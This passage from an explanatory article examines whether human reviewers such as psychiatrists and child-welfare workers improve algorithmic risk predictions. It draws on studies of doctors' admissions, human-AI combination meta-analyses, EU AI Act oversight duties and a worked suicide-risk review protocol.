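3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions. Count the errors in the resulting data, then repeat the whole procedure, perhaps 1,000 times.
4. Compare the expert's real predictions with the shuffled ones. If the expert knew nothing beyond the algorithm's facts, the real predictions should fit the outcomes no better than the shuffled ones. If they make fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the expert was using information that the algorithm did not have.

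Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin level. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome. A bad outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

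| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' overall accuracy was 55%, because they admitted 86% of patients although about 42% had a bad outcome. A cut-off at a score of 1 was more accurate and missed hardly any more of the patients in danger. On these figures alone, a hospital might replace the doctors' decision with the score.

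The swapping test suggests that the doctors knew something useful beyond the nine facts. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, a swap changed the number of errors in only 44. In those pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44. If they had known only the nine facts, they would have been right in about 22. They may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make bleeding worse but are not part of the score.

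The test doesn't measure how useful the doctors' knowledge is, and 44 pairs in 1,000 is not many. It also doesn't show that the hospital needs a doctor's judgement, because a better algorithm might include the same facts. Admission can also influence the outcome, since a patient already in hospital is more likely to get an urgent procedure. Different specialists decided on those procedures, and the researchers counted patients who came back, which probably reduces this problem.

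A simple calculation shows how a weak forecaster can improve a strong tool. Suppose the tool's score has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome and a psychiatrist's rating has a correlation of 0.20. If the score and the rating are unrelated to each other, the best weighted combination has a correlation of:

√(0.50² + 0.20²) = 0.54

But if the rating correlates at 0.40 with the score, the combination stays at 0.50, because the overlap accounts for all of the psychiatrist's accuracy (0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20). The psychiatrist improves the prediction only in the first case, despite being equally accurate in both.

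Running the swapping test on suicide forecasts would take a lot of data. If 2.4% of emergency patients attempt suicide within 90 days and clinicians rate a fifth of them high risk, only about 15 in every 1,000 pairs of patients would differ in both rating and outcome.

### When combining people and AI helps

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, nurses ask many patients up to six questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. In *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022) combined the answers with the score of a model that used only health records. Their data covered 120,398 visits, and a recorded suicide attempt followed 205 of them within 30 days. The AUC was 0.73 for the records model, 0.82 for a formula based on the answers, and 0.87 to 0.89 for different ways of combining the two.

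Most of the gain came from patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They accounted for about 96% of visits and 31% of the attempts. Their answers hardly distinguished them from one another, but their records did. To catch 82% of the attempts, the hospital would have had to flag about 43% of visits using the answers alone, but 25% using the combined scores. For a hospital that could flag only 5% of visits, the combined scores were hardly better than the answers alone.

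The nurses in this study collected facts and a formula combined them. Nobody overruled a score, as a psychiatrist would by deciding that an estimate of 3% feels too low. Nock and colleagues found that including Boston clinicians' assessments in a formula also improved predictions from health records, but added almost nothing when the formula already had patients' answers to a questionnaire.

When people combine the information themselves, the results are usually worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed over 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with an AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

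Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Most experiments never tested the AI alone, so they could not detect whether adding people made the results worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could contribute to the second figure. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

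Human review can lower accuracy if the reviewer can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 60%. If the reviewer replaces the AI's answer with their own in a fifth of cases, chosen more or less at random, accuracy falls to 76%.

A human reviewer and an AI should do better together if the reviewer has facts that the AI lacks and a fixed rule weighs them. Giving each the part of the work they do best should also help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

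Reviewers can also improve on an AI when they can check its answers. *DeepFact* (2026) had experts judge whether claims in long research reports were correct. Working alone, they felt confident but were right on only 60.8% of the test claims. They did better when they audited an AI's verdict and its reasons, and improved further as the AI got stronger. In this task, the AI's reasons can point the expert to a source that settles whether a claim is correct. A psychiatrist has no such source for whether a patient will attempt suicide next month. A psychiatrist who reads the same records as the AI and then adjusts its estimate should expect to make it worse.

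### Catching a faulty score

Reviewers may be better at noticing that a score is based on wrong information. Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. A software fault then set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

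In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and found that the workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. The workers had heard the caller and could open the family's records, so a low score for a family with several earlier investigations, for instance, would have looked odd to them.

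"Wrong" here means different from what the tool should have shown, so the study doesn't establish that the workers' decisions made children safer. Most of the errors were also small. But the result fits the evidence from probation if people are good at spotting bad inputs and poor at improving a correct calculation. It also suggests that reviewers need to see the underlying facts, because they can't spot a missing record from a score of 6 alone.

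De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two opposite dangers. In automation bias, people follow a tool despite information that it is wrong. In algorithm aversion, which researchers have observed mostly in forecasting tasks, people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Suicide-risk tools seem especially likely to provoke aversion, because if a tool's PPV is 5%, 19 of every 20 flags will look like mistakes even when the tool works as intended.

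### How a reviewer can make a bad tool acceptable

A reviewer who can't improve a tool may still make people more willing to accept it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people often can't. The requirement then gives a false sense of security. Both the agency that uses a faulty tool and the company that sold it can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision.

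A human reviewer may take the blame for a decision they had little chance to change. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Green would place the main duty on institutions. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public could review both. The agency could still propose human reviewers. It could cite evidence such as De-Arteaga's study, but only if its reviewers' task and access to the facts were similar to those in the study.

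### Thresholds, procedure and responsibility

The other contributions a reviewer might make don't depend on forecasting, but a hospital should still test them. One is choosing the risk threshold for offering extra help. If one psychiatrist uses 2% and another uses 10%, a patient with a 5% risk will get extra help only when the first is on duty. The hospital should therefore set the usual threshold in advance, for example by comparing net benefit.

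A reviewer can still see when the usual threshold doesn't suit a patient. A follow-up call does little harm to most people, but it could endanger someone whose violent partner might answer the phone. The psychiatrist can arrange another form of contact without having to predict a suicide attempt. The hospital can check how consistent reviewers are by giving several of them the same cases and comparing their decisions.

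Checking procedure is also a reasonable job for someone who forecasts poorly. A psychiatrist can see that nobody asked about pills at home, or that a safety plan lists a brother who has died as the person to call. Software can find an empty field but may not notice that the brother is dead. The hospital can add invented records with known faults to the reviewers' work and count how many of the faults they find.

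Taking responsibility means that a particular person explains the decision to the patient, listens to objections and can change it. A patient may object that the "overdose" in her records was an accidental double dose, which is also information the AI didn't have. Accountability may also make the reviewer more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias.

Reviewers need enough time to do any of this. Someone who reviews 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. A hospital can check how long reviews take and how often a patient's objection changes a decision, because a reviewer is responsible in name only if objections never have any effect.

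### What European law expects

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice faults, interpret its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation" and to stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

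These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The earlier date would probably apply to a tool for sorting emergency patients, but the later date may apply if the tool counts as a medical device.

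The power to reverse an output is useful only if the overseer can recognise when to use it. Article 14 seems to assume that information about the system will be enough for this, which is plausible for some systems. When an AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. They can do this by comparing the two faces, but two psychiatrists reviewing a suicide forecast have nothing to compare it with and may share the same mistakes.

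The article's stated aim, however, is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is broader than accuracy. A psychiatrist who corrects the records or hears a patient's objection serves that aim without forecasting anything. A hospital could therefore comply by giving its reviewers tasks they can do well.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act pays too little attention to how design and working conditions cause this bias. If a reviewer has only two minutes per case, a warning about relying too much on AI does not give them more time. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that organisations often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It says they should instead be able to state who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what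 triggers an intervention and where a problem goes next.

### A review of one case

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department after telling a friend that she wants to die. The hospital gives every suicidal patient an assessment, a safety plan and a follow-up call. It uses an AI only to help decide who also gets daily calls for two weeks. The hospital has set the threshold for those calls at a 5% risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days. If she is in immediate danger, staff act without waiting for a score.

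| Step | Who acts | Information available | What the hospital logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interview | Nurse | The patient and her records, but no AI estimate | Answers to fixed questions, and the nurse's own estimate of the risk |
| 2. Check of the facts | Psychiatrist | The records, the answers and a list of the AI's inputs, but no estimates | Each correction and its source |
| 3. Estimate | AI | The corrected inputs | The estimate, the model version and any missing inputs |
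| 4. Decision | Psychiatrist | Everything so far, and the threshold | Whether the psychiatrist overrules the AI, the fact that justifies it and who confirmed it |
| 5. Second opinion, if the psychiatrist wants to withhold calls that the AI's estimate supports | Another psychiatrist | Everything except the first psychiatrist's decision | A separate decision and the reason |
| 6. Conversation | Psychiatrist and patient | The decision and the main facts behind it | Her objections, any changes, and whom she can contact |

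The nurse gives an estimate before seeing the AI's, so the hospital can later use the swapping test to check whether nurses' estimates contain information that the AI's lack. The psychiatrist checks the facts before seeing any estimate because people may look harder for errors when they dislike the result.

During the interview, the woman mentions an overdose two years ago, when she was living abroad. It isn't in her records. The psychiatrist adds it to the inputs, and the AI's estimate is 7% instead of 3%. The woman gets the daily calls without anyone having to overrule the AI.

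If the estimate had stayed at 3%, the psychiatrist could still have given the patient the calls after her sister phoned about a farewell letter. The letter is a specific fact that someone can confirm, and the AI had no way to include it. Under these rules, an impression that the patient was evasive would not be enough to overrule the AI, but the psychiatrist can record it so that the hospital can later test whether such impressions improve the forecast.

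The psychiatrist may decide alone to give a patient the calls but needs a second opinion to withhold them, because a patient wrongly denied help could die. This rule will encourage upward overrides, like those of the probation officers. The hospital should therefore track how many places these overrides fill, since each may leave another patient without calls.

Hospitals will need a long time to learn from outcomes whether the overrides help. If 2.4% of 10,000 patients attempt suicide within 90 days and psychiatrists overrule the AI for 5% of patients, the 500 overruled cases would include only about 12 attempts, assuming those patients were at average risk. Several hospitals would have to pool their data and allow for attempts that the calls prevented.

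The hospital can learn from the logged reasons much sooner, by checking whether the cited facts were true and whether the AI's inputs already covered them. If psychiatrists keep citing the same fact, such as a recent eviction, it is too common to be a broken-leg exception. The nurses should then ask every patient about it, so that the hospital can test it as an input to the AI.
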